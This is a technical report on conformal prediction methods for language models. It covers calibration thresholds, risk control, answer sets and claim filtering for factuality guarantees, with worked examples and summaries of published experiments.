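# Conformal factuality and calibrated abstention in language models: answer sets, claim filtering and declining to answer

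## What conformal prediction guarantees, and why free text is hard for it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model to produce a set of candidate predictions, with a failure rate the user chooses. If the user chooses 10%, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. It works with any model, even an inaccurate one, but it needs a sample of cases with known answers, and new cases must come from the same source as that sample.

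Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. Conformal methods can quantify the risk of error. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the term conformal factuality for a guarantee that a model's answer is correct with a probability the user sets. Calibrated abstention is the related practice of declining to answer when confidence falls below a threshold, which the developer sets using questions with checked answers.

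### Setting the threshold

Most applications use split conformal prediction. The name refers to a split of the data: one part goes into building the model, and a separate part, the calibration set, serves only to set a threshold. For a language model the calibration set is a list of n questions with checked answers. The procedure also needs a score s(x, y), a number for how badly answer y fits question x according to the model. Larger means less confident here. On a multiple-choice question the score could be one minus the probability that the model gives to option y. With the score fixed, the recipe in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, runs as follows:

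1. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question. This gives n numbers.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most q̂. These answers form the prediction set.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. It may return one option for an easy question and all four for a hard one.

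Coverage is the share of questions for which the set contains the correct answer. The theorem puts it at 1 − α or more:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new question, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set. The one assumption is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent. A list of last year's exam questions followed by a question from a live user generally does not.

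The proof goes like this. Write s₁, …, sₙ for the calibration scores and sₙ₊₁ for the score of the correct answer to the new question, which nobody knows yet. The same fixed function produces all n+1 scores from exchangeable data, so the scores are exchangeable too. Suppose there are no ties. Then sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, that is, when sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores, which has probability

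k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but it requires the developer to fix the score function before looking at the calibration questions. The guarantee no longer holds if they compare two models on the calibration set, keep the better one and then set its threshold on the same questions.

The "+1" in the rank accounts for the new question. With 100 calibration questions and a 90% target, the conformal rule takes the 91st smallest score, which gives coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest score would have worked for 90 of the 100 calibration questions, but its coverage on a new question would be 90/101, or 89.1%. Without ties, coverage also exceeds the target 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1), which is less than one percentage point here. Ties can raise that limit by up to the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones.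 This can matter for language models because a popular score counts how many of, say, ten sampled answers agree, and so takes only a few values. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks the ties.

### What the average runs over

The probability in the theorem is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new question. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. Coverage can still be high on easy topics and low on hard ones. An unlucky calibration set can also push coverage below the target, and a developer who calibrates only once will have that lower coverage for as long as the threshold stays in use.

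True coverage varies with the calibration set. Suppose that the scores are continuous and the questions are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability and is needed for this result. For a fixed calibration set, true coverage is F(q̂), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the score. Applying F to the scores turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so across calibration sets F(q̂) has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which is Beta(k, n+1−k). For 99 questions and α = 0.1 this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9, variance 0.9 × 0.1/101 and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. True coverage is below 90% for a little under half of such calibration sets and below 85% for about 6% of them.

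The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n, the number of calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 as a rule of thumb, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. Measuring coverage on fresh questions adds more noise. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 points for a single trial with 99 calibration questions and 100 test questions. Chance alone could therefore produce a reported coverage of 86% or 94% in one such trial, so neither result is evidence against the theorem or for a better method.

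The size of the calibration set also limits how low an error rate α the user can choose. The threshold is the calibration score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and there are only n scores, so α must be at least 1/(n+1). For a smaller α, the convention is to set the threshold to infinity. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction set is useless because it contains every possible answer. With 99 questions, the lowest usable error rate is 1%, at which the threshold is the largest calibration score. An error rate of one in a thousand requires 999 checked questions, and for medical or legal text an expert may have to check each one.

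### Bounding a loss, and bounding it for most calibration sets

"Contains the correct answer or does not" is too coarse for many outputs. A ten-sentence answer with one error in it is better than one with eight. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the miss with any loss L(λ) that never exceeds some number B and never rises as the setting λ becomes more cautious. Their rule picks the least cautious setting λ̂ for which

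(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the new question stays within the target, E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. The term B/(n+1) stands for the new question's loss, which is unknown and so enters at its worst possible value. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then 99 questions and α = 0.1 leave room for nine misses, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score once more. Conformal prediction is therefore a special case. The theorem has one further condition: at the most cautious setting, the loss must already be no greater than α. An empty answer can meet it. A system that returns every answer it managed to sample may not.

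The guarantee can fail if the loss rises as λ becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses of this kind whose expected value comes as close to B as one likes, whatever α the user chose. The share of false claims in an answer is an ordinary example of a loss that can rise, since deleting a true claim can raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by replacing each loss at λ with the worst value it takes at λ or any more cautious setting, but this makes the output very cautious if the loss moves up and down a lot. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that averaging the losses before making this replacement gives a lower curve, but its rule compares that curve with α directly, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A loss that never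 rises makes the choice of threshold stable (roughly, one more example would change the outcome little), and this stability yields the bound. A procedure that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too.

Learn-then-test changes the kind of guarantee. It bounds the chance of drawing a bad calibration set, where conformal risk control only bounds the average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates present it as hypothesis testing. For each candidate setting λ on a grid, the null hypothesis is that the true risk R(λ), the expected loss at that setting, exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value against this hypothesis. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²) when R̂(λ) is below α. Testing many settings raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the user has to correct for it, either by dividing the tolerance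 δ by the number of settings or by testing them in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. Any setting λ̂ that passes then satisfies

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

with the probability taken over calibration sets. The loss may rise and fall freely. The cost is data, and how much depends on the inequality: with 99 questions, α = 0.1 and no errors at all, the Hoeffding p-value is still 0.14, too weak to pass even at δ = 0.1. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value for the same perfect record is about 0.00003.

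### Why free text is hard

Step 3 of the recipe loops over four options on a multiple-choice exam, but on an open question it would have to loop over every possible string of text, which is infeasible. Mohri and Hashimoto give this as one of two reasons why conformal prediction had had limited success with language models. The other is that the resulting sets are too large to use.

Listing the candidates is still possible for a single token, but even then the sets are large. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied a standard conformal method to the next token from Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. At a 90% coverage target, the average set held 847 tokens. I would take that as an order of magnitude at most, because the same preprint reports 76% coverage for one variant with the same target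 and 3,000 calibration examples, and a correctly calibrated procedure should practically never fall that far short. Mohri and Hashimoto also point out that coverage guarantees on tokens do not convert into correctness guarantees on whole answers.

So developers work with a limited sample of answers from the model, which may not include a correct one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, observe that the usual score for a calibration question is undefined when none of its sampled answers is correct. Step 1 requires the score of a correct answer, and the sample doesn't contain one.

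A separate problem is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. In Kotla and Kotla's test, the prediction set for the atomic number of oxygen contained both "8" and "eight". The model splits its probability between these two wordings, so each looks less certain than the answer is. A set of paraphrases can also look like several different answers when it contains only one. For a paragraph-long answer, the number of equivalent wordings has no practical limit.

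Once wording varies, a program can no longer mark answers by comparing letters. A person or an automated checker has to decide whether "a farm near Hodgenville" agrees with a reference answer that names the farm. Li and colleagues write this judge as a function that returns 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 if they do not. Mohri and Hashimoto use entailment, counting an answer as correct if the reference text implies it. They stress that the theorem works with any such judge, whether a domain expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. The guarantee therefore applies to correctness as the judge marks it, including any mistakes the judge makes.

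These difficulties don't affect the proof, which only needs one number per question, however that number is produced. We can therefore avoid the endless list of strings by ordering the possible outputs for each question from bold to cautious, with higher settings giving more cautious outputs. The most cautious output, such as an empty answer, must always count as acceptable. A calibration question's score is the lowest setting at which its output and all more cautious outputs are acceptable. As before, we take the k-th smallest of these scores, and we run the new question at that setting. The same ranking argument shows that the output is acceptable with probability at least 1 − α. However, because the most cautious output is always acceptable, a weak system can keep this guarantee by saying almost nothing.

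### Where the confidence comes from

Whether the output is worth having depends on the confidence score. Angelopoulos and Bates make the point with an extreme case: if the scores are pure random noise, the method returns a random selection of answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage. These are the usual scores for language models:

- Token probability: the probability that the model gives to the tokens of the answer, often averaged over its length, since long answers otherwise look unlikely.
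- Agreement among samples: the share of repeated answers to the same question that match the answer under test.
- Semantic entropy: group the sampled answers by meaning and compute −Σ p log p over the groups' probabilities p. It is zero if all samples mean the same and grows as they scatter.
- Stated confidence: ask the model how sure it is and use the number it gives.
- An entailment model: a separate model estimates whether a source text, or the other samples, implies the answer.

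These signals have different requirements and limits. Token probability requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a commercial service may not expose, while stated confidence requires only a prompt. Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, so it can inform a decision to decline but cannot rank one candidate answer above another. Agreement between samples cannot reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. Many systems therefore combine several signals. Li and colleagues combine a token-based uncertainty measure with the similarity between samples. They then use an entailment model to group answers that share a meaning, and weight the result by the size of the group. Mohri and Hashimoto use sample agreement and prompt the model for its own uncertainty, and they expect their method to improve as better scores appear.

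When the score indicates doubt, a system can respond in several ways. If asked where Abraham Lincoln was born, it can offer several answers, such as Hodgenville, Kentucky, and Springfield, Illinois, and leave the choice to the reader. It can give a less specific answer, such as "in Kentucky", which is less likely to be wrong than the name of a farm. It can also decline to answer. These methods leave the model unchanged and apply a calibrated threshold to the score. A designer can instead train or instruct the model to hold back when it is likely to be wrong, but then the theorem above offers no guarantee unless someone adds a calibration step afterwards.

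## Returning a set of candidate answers

A language model that gets a question wrong on its first attempt may get it right on the third, so a system can draw several answers and return all those that pass a calibrated threshold. In principle the user loses nothing, because, as Li and colleagues point out, anyone who wants a single answer can still take the highest-scoring one in the set. They compared the accuracy of the model's most likely answer with the share of questions for which at least one of 20 samples was acceptable, meaning that it agreed with the reference answer under their matching rule. The second figure was generally higher, and the gap widened when they required a closer match. Some of that gap means little, since 20 answers to a yes-or-no question will often include both yes and no. But when a question has many possible answers, returning only one can leave out a correct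 answer that the model would have produced in other samples.

The size of the set also shows the user how uncertain the model is. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares a prediction set to a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of the conditions that fit a patient's symptoms.

### When the options are known

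Multiple-choice questions are the easy case because the system can score every option and the correct one is always among them. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an open model from early 2023, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. They averaged the model's probabilities for the letters A to D over ten prompts and scored each option as one minus its average probability. For each subject, they calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

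Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects, but the sets were large:

| Subject | Average set size at 90% | Average set size at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Options picked at random | 3.6 | 3.2 |

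The last row is calculated by arithmetic. A random selection of options contains the correct one with probability equal to its average size divided by four, so it needs 3.6 options on average to reach 90%. In formal logic and college chemistry, LLaMA-13B's sets were about that large, so they gave the user almost no information even though the guarantee held. In marketing they were much smaller than random selection would need. Within each subject, the model's first choice was also right far more often when the set held a single option than when it held several, so set size separated easy questions from hard ones.

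These sizes describe one model from 2023, and a more accurate model would produce smaller sets. Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, and this result depends less on the model. With a threshold from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%. The shortfall was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar selection of 16 subjects but calibrates on all of them together, then measures coverage in each. A pooled threshold guarantees 90% coverage only over the mixture of subjects.

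*Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a more recent example. It used more than 10,000 claims that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and January 2026. PolitiFact gives each claim one of six ratings, so the task is a multiple-choice question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. At 90% coverage and without further evidence, the sets typically contained both true and false ratings, so a fact-checker could not use them to decide whether to believe the claim. When the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets became small enough to be useful.

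The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the article explains why PolitiFact chose its rating, so a model given the article mostly needs to recognise a conclusion someone else has reached. A fact-checker working on a new claim has no such article. Both models are small and date from 2024, so Nechita's first result is weak evidence about what larger current models could do unaided.

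### Why sets of next tokens are not enough

A model writes free text one token at a time, and each token is in effect a multiple-choice question with the whole vocabulary as its options. This makes it possible to build a conformal set for each token and combine the sets, but this approach has two problems besides the size of such sets.

First, errors accumulate. If each set contains the right token with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then all the sets in a 100-token answer contain the right token with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that to 90%, each step would need an error rate of about 0.00105, and the threshold for that rate is finite only with at least 949 calibration examples. These figures assume independence. Without it, 100 steps with a 1% error rate each could have a combined error rate anywhere from 1%, if all the misses fall on the same answers, to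 100%, if they never coincide.

The second problem is that each token depends on those before it. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes this as a violation of exchangeability. During calibration, the earlier tokens come from a correct reference text. In use, the model generates them and may already have made a mistake, so the new step is not like the calibration steps.

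In *COVER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to stop error from accumulating across tokens. They build on an earlier conformal version of beam search, a procedure that extends several partial answers in parallel and drops the weak ones. The earlier version sets a threshold at each step, and its guarantee for an answer of L tokens is (1 − α)^L. They instead choose all the thresholds together, making them as strict as possible while a share 1 − α of the calibration answers still pass every one. They also group tokens whose scores have similar distributions and give each group its own threshold, because a single threshold would mostly reflect common tokens and could discard a rare but correct one early on.

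Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the miss rate for whole answers by α plus correction terms for every position and every group. They describe the result as independent of the answer's length, which is true only in the limit of unlimited calibration data. One of the corrections is 3·log(3/δ)/n, where n is the number of calibration examples in the group and δ is the tolerance assigned to it. With 100 positions of one group each, 1,000 calibration answers, and a total tolerance of 0.05 split evenly (δ = 0.0005), this correction alone adds up to about 2.6, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability is never above 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 52,000 calibration answers. The main text reports no experiments that might show whether the method does better in practice than its bound. Even a perfect version would only guarantee that the set contains the reference text word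 for word, which is the wrong target for a question that has many correct wordings.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, avoid tokens altogether. They treat a whole answer as the unit and calibrate the procedure that collects answers. It has three thresholds:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
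3. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached λ₃, or if the number of samples has reached a fixed limit. Otherwise return to step 1.

A simplified case shows why a stopping rule can give a guarantee. If each sample were independently acceptable with a known probability p, the chance of k failures in a row would be (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and a target error rate of 10%, seven samples would be enough, since 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. In practice p is unknown and differs between questions, so Quach and colleagues stop sampling when the set's confidence score reaches a calibrated threshold.

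Learn-then-test calibration runs the procedure on n calibration questions for each combination of the three thresholds and counts the misses, meaning questions for which the final set contains no acceptable answer. The p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is no larger than this count. With 99 questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single combination passes with up to four misses, since four give a p-value of 0.025 and five give 0.061. Conformal risk control would allow nine misses on the same data. Learn-then-test is stricter because its guarantee holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets.

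To avoid a heavy correction for testing many combinations of thresholds, Quach and colleagues first use part of the calibration data to find the combinations with the best trade-off between coverage and efficiency, and rank these by how likely they are to pass. They then test them in that order on the remaining data. Of the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the smallest sets and the fewest unnecessary samples. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds.

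They tried this on three tasks, with a limit of 20 samples per input and δ = 0.05:

- Chest X-ray reports, from a small model that they had trained for the purpose. A report is acceptable if an automatic labeller assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report.
- News summaries, from a fine-tuned T5-XL model. A summary is acceptable if its word overlap with a human summary is high enough (a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35).
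- Trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, answered by LLaMA-13B. An answer is acceptable only if it matches a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation.

Over 100 trials per task, the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, a baseline confidence score that only counts samples needed sets that were, averaged over the range of targets, more than twice as large as those needed by scores based on the model's own probabilities. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were comparable in size. Scoring a set by its best member wasted the fewest samples overall.

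In one example from Quach and colleagues, a news story about boat debris off the Oregon coast, the first acceptable summary was the 19th sample. By then the set held eight summaries, seven of them unacceptable and most of them near-paraphrases of each other. The acceptable one had the second-lowest score, so a reader who trusted the scores would have chosen an unacceptable one. In another example, the procedure stopped after three reports on an X-ray. The third counted as acceptable even though it placed scarring in the wrong lung, because the 14 labels don't record which lung is affected. Quach and colleagues list an error rate of 0.7 for these examples. Under their definition, that guarantees an acceptable answer in only 30% of sets, although one caption gives 0.3 as the limit on failures.

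Strict matching rules do less harm than lenient ones. Quach and colleagues prove that if the rule used in calibration accepts only answers that are truly acceptable, the guarantee also holds for true acceptability. Exact matching on trivia questions roughly meets this condition. It also rejects some correct answers, so the real miss rate should be lower than the measured one, but the sets are larger than necessary.

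Each answer in a set of long answers may also mix true and false statements, so Quach and colleagues calibrate a further threshold that selects individual sentences. The same kind of guarantee applies, so the selected sentences are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. In the X-ray example, the method selected the statement that the heart's outline was normal, which was correct, and left out the statement about scarring.

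### Assuming that a correct answer is in the sample

Quach and colleagues need the model's token probabilities for their scores. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, use only the text of the answers. They sample several answers to each question and group them by meaning. An answer's uncertainty is one minus the average of two quantities: the share of samples that have its meaning, and a measure of how similar it is to all the groups, weighted by their frequency. In symbols,

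U(y) = 1 − ½·F(y) − ½·(1/K)·Σₖ S(y, yₖ)·F(yₖ),

where F is the frequency of a meaning, K is the number of groups, yₖ is an answer from group k, and S is a similarity score between two answers.

Suppose seven of ten samples give Hodgenville as Lincoln's birthplace and three give Springfield, and the similarity between the two answers is 0.2. Hodgenville has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.35 − 0.19 = 0.46, and Springfield has 1 − 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.74. With a threshold of 0.6, the answer set contains only Hodgenville, and with 0.8 it contains both.

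Wang and colleagues set the threshold with the standard conformal procedure. The score of a calibration question is the uncertainty of its correct sampled answer, or of the one closest to the reference if several are correct. They therefore require at least one correct sample for every calibration question, and they assume there is one for every new question.

They tested seven models on four datasets, with ten candidate answers per question and α = 0.1. Coverage was above 90% for all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The average set size ranged from 1.03 answers, for LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on TriviaQA, to 4.28, for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the medical exam questions of MedQA.

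The uncertainty score helped only a little in choosing an answer from the set. On MedQA, every set from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat contained a correct answer, but Wang and colleagues got only 40.8% accuracy by picking the least uncertain answer from each set, compared with 37.9% for the model's most likely answer. Some of the gap between 100% and 40.8% may arise because the two figures cover different questions, if the coverage test left out those without a correct sample. Across the five models and three datasets for which they report this comparison, picking from the set raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. A guarantee that the set contains a correct answer is therefore most useful to a user who can recognise that answer.

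The guarantee applies only to questions for which the model samples a correct answer, so it is more limited than the coverage figures suggest. If the model samples a correct answer for 85% of questions, and the set keeps it in 90% of those cases, the set contains a correct answer for only 76.5% of all questions. The user cannot tell which questions have no correct answer in the sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as the first limitation of their method, and say that a real application would need some way to check whether the sample contains a correct answer.

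### The minimum achievable risk

Li and colleagues drop this assumption. They start from the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is acceptable, which this report calls the sampling ceiling. No set drawn from the samples can have higher coverage.

 Its complement is a floor under the error rate, which Li and colleagues call the minimum risk level.

To calibrate without a correct sample for every question, they replace the score with a loss of 1 if the set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. The set keeps answers whose confidence F, between 0 and 1, is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ gives a larger set. If no sample for a question is acceptable, the loss is 1 at any λ. The loss never rises as the set grows, so they can use conformal risk control to choose the smallest λ for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where m of the n calibration questions are missed.

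Li and colleagues compute the floor on the error rate by dividing the number of calibration questions with no acceptable sample by n + 1. If 30 of 199 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, the floor is 30/200 = 0.15. But even a set that contains every sample misses those 30 questions, so the rule can be met only at error rates of (30 + 1)/200 = 0.155 or higher. If a user asks for an error rate of 15.2%, no threshold satisfies the rule, even though the request is above the stated floor. The cause is a slip in the derivation, where Li and colleagues describe counting the new question as a miss but omit it from their formula. With their default of 2,000 calibration questions, the difference is only 0.05 percentage points.

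Chance matters more, because the floor is estimated from the calibration questions. Suppose the model has no acceptable sample for 20% of questions. About one in twenty calibration sets of 199 questions would still contain 30 or fewer such questions, and the rule would then allow a target of 15.5%, which no set of samples can meet. A question with no acceptable sample violates the theorem's condition on the most cautious setting, so the guarantee is only approximate for targets close to the floor.

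Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets of general, scientific, medical and financial questions. They drew 20 samples per question and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. Coverage typically missed the target below the floor, but stayed close to the target or exceeded it above the floor. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less.

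Sets became smaller as the allowed error rate α rose, and larger when the matching rule was stricter. Their size also depends on the confidence score, which compares the number of samples that share an answer's meaning with the number that share the most common meaning. If 16 of 20 samples agree, the other four receive low confidence and are usually left out of the set. If all 20 differ, none has an advantage and many are included. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the score, set sizes changed but coverage hardly did.

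Merging near-duplicates, defined as answers with a similarity above 0.9, made the sets smaller in every comparison. Merging makes a set easier to read, but it happens after calibration, so the theorem does not cover the merged set. A similarity model may rate "in 1912" and "in 1913" as near-duplicates, and merging them could remove the correct year. The procedure of Quach and colleagues is safer in this respect because it rejects duplicates while building the set, and the calibration counts any correct answer lost that way as a miss.

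## Removing doubtful claims from a single answer

A prediction set leaves the user to choose among several answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality returns one answer, after deleting the claims in it that are most likely to be false. This works even when no sampled answer is correct, because deleting enough claims always leaves an answer that counts as correct, even if it is empty. The risk is that the method deletes too much for the answer to be useful.

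### How one answer stands for a set

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the truth, so Mohri and Hashimoto first had to connect a single answer with a set. They used entailment, which is also their test of correctness. Each answer y stands for the set E(y) of all statements that entail it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" contains "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky" and every other statement that places his birth in the state. "Lincoln was born in the United States" is vaguer, so its set is larger and also includes every statement that places his birth in Illinois. An answer that claims nothing has the largest set, because every statement entails it.

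The reference answer y* is that Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. E(y) contains y* exactly when y* entails y, that is, when y is correct. A coverage guarantee for the set is therefore a correctness guarantee for the answer. The system doesn't have to list the set's members, and it can enlarge the set by making the answer less specific.

### Splitting, scoring, deleting and merging

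Mohri and Hashimoto make an answer less specific by removing parts of it:

1. Split the model's answer into short claims that someone could check separately.
2. Give each claim a score. Higher means more confident here.
3. Delete the claims whose scores are too low.
4. Merge the remaining claims into a new text.

To set the threshold, the system runs steps 1 and 2 on n calibration questions, and a judge labels every claim as true or false. Each calibration answer then gets one number, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The threshold must be at least this high to remove every false claim in that answer. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible number. As before, the threshold is the number at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest.

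If the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable, their numbers are all different and α is at least 1/(n+1), the theorem is

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound follows from the ranking argument in the first section, with the empty answer as the most cautious output. The upper bound needs two more conditions. Raising the threshold must never turn a correct output into an incorrect one, which holds if the system only deletes claims. The model's unfiltered answers must also contain errors more often than the user's target allows. If 95% of them are already correct and the user asks for 80%, the filtered answers will be correct at least 95% of the time.

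Suppose that the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration answers have these scores:

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70, and only claims scoring above it are kept. This would remove every false claim from eight of the nine calibration answers, while the ninth would keep the false claim that scored 0.90. A new answer has an 8/10 chance of having no false claims after filtering.

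Now suppose the model answers a question about Lincoln with four claims: he was the 16th president (0.95), he was born in Kentucky (0.85), he was born in Hodgenville (0.65), and he was born in 1808 (0.50). The filter keeps the first two. It deletes the wrong birth year, since Lincoln was born in 1809, but also deletes the true claim that he was born in Hodgenville. With α = 0.1, a single calibration answer containing a false claim with very high confidence raises the threshold to 0.90, and only the claim about the presidency remains.

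With α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, but there are only nine values. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the filter removes every claim from every answer. A finite threshold at this error rate requires at least 19 calibration answers.

Only the highest-scoring false claim in a calibration answer affects the threshold. An answer with six false claims, the highest scoring 0.55, has the same effect as an answer whose only false claim scores 0.55.

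### What merging may not do

The judge labels claims separately, but the user reads them merged into one text. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore assume that merging neither adds nor drops claims, so the reference entails the merged text exactly when it entails every claim that went into it. The assumption also means that the judge has to check each claim only once. Otherwise, it would have to check every filtered version of the answer, and an answer with ten claims has up to eleven versions, depending on the threshold.

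Merging the remaining claims into a text can break the lower bound only by adding something, since leaving something out does not normally make a text false. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 merged the claims and was told to add nothing, but it sometimes did. One problem asked for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 had wrongly evaluated i⁻²⁵ as i when it is −i, and the filter deleted that step. The merged text then stated that the sum equals i + i⁻²⁵ + i, a line that does not appear in the original answer. That line is correct, but a model that adds correct steps can also add wrong ones, and the threshold does not account for those. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the separate claims next to the merged text so that they can compare the two.

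### The original experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, so their figures are now history as far as the model is concerned. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, a benchmark for the accuracy of long answers; Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches; and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They had found many errors in labels that crowd workers had produced for earlier studies, so they labelled every claim themselves with the help of Google. A claim could be factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They accepted the first two and counted an unverifiable claim as an error, which makes the test stricter than a plain count of falsehoods. (A later section takes up what such labelling rules do to the guarantee.)

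They compared GPT-4's stated confidence with sample agreement, which they call frequency: GPT-4 wrote five alternative answers to the same question, and a further prompt checked whether each of them supported the claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. Frequency gave particularly good results:

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before filtering | Gain from filtering | Claims removed |
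| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | about 25% | about 55 points | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 15 points | about a tenth |

The method was most useful on biographies, where about three in four unfiltered answers contained at least one claim that Mohri and Hashimoto did not accept. At α = 0.2, the filter removed around half the claims from most biographies, rather than emptying the hard ones and leaving the easy ones alone. It did remove every claim from some, which makes abstention the extreme case of claim filtering. For the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, the merged text only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

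A filtered answer can also mislead by omission. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filter kept only the claims about the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. These were correct, but a reader who wanted a different John Estes would no longer learn that there might be others.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured correctness on the other. On average, correctness closely followed the target. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, so a target of 80% could easily come out as 71% or 89%. Chance alone explains a spread of this size. With 25 calibration questions and 25 test questions, the theoretical standard deviation is about 11 percentage points at α = 0.2 and about 7 at α = 0.1.

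### Tolerating some false claims

A long answer counts as a failure if even one of its claims is false. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a more lenient version, partial factuality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that at least a fraction a of the remaining claims are true.

Deleting a true claim can lower the share of remaining claims that are true, for example from three in four to two in three. The number for each calibration answer is therefore the lowest threshold at which the answer passes and keeps passing at every higher one. Only the lower bound still holds.

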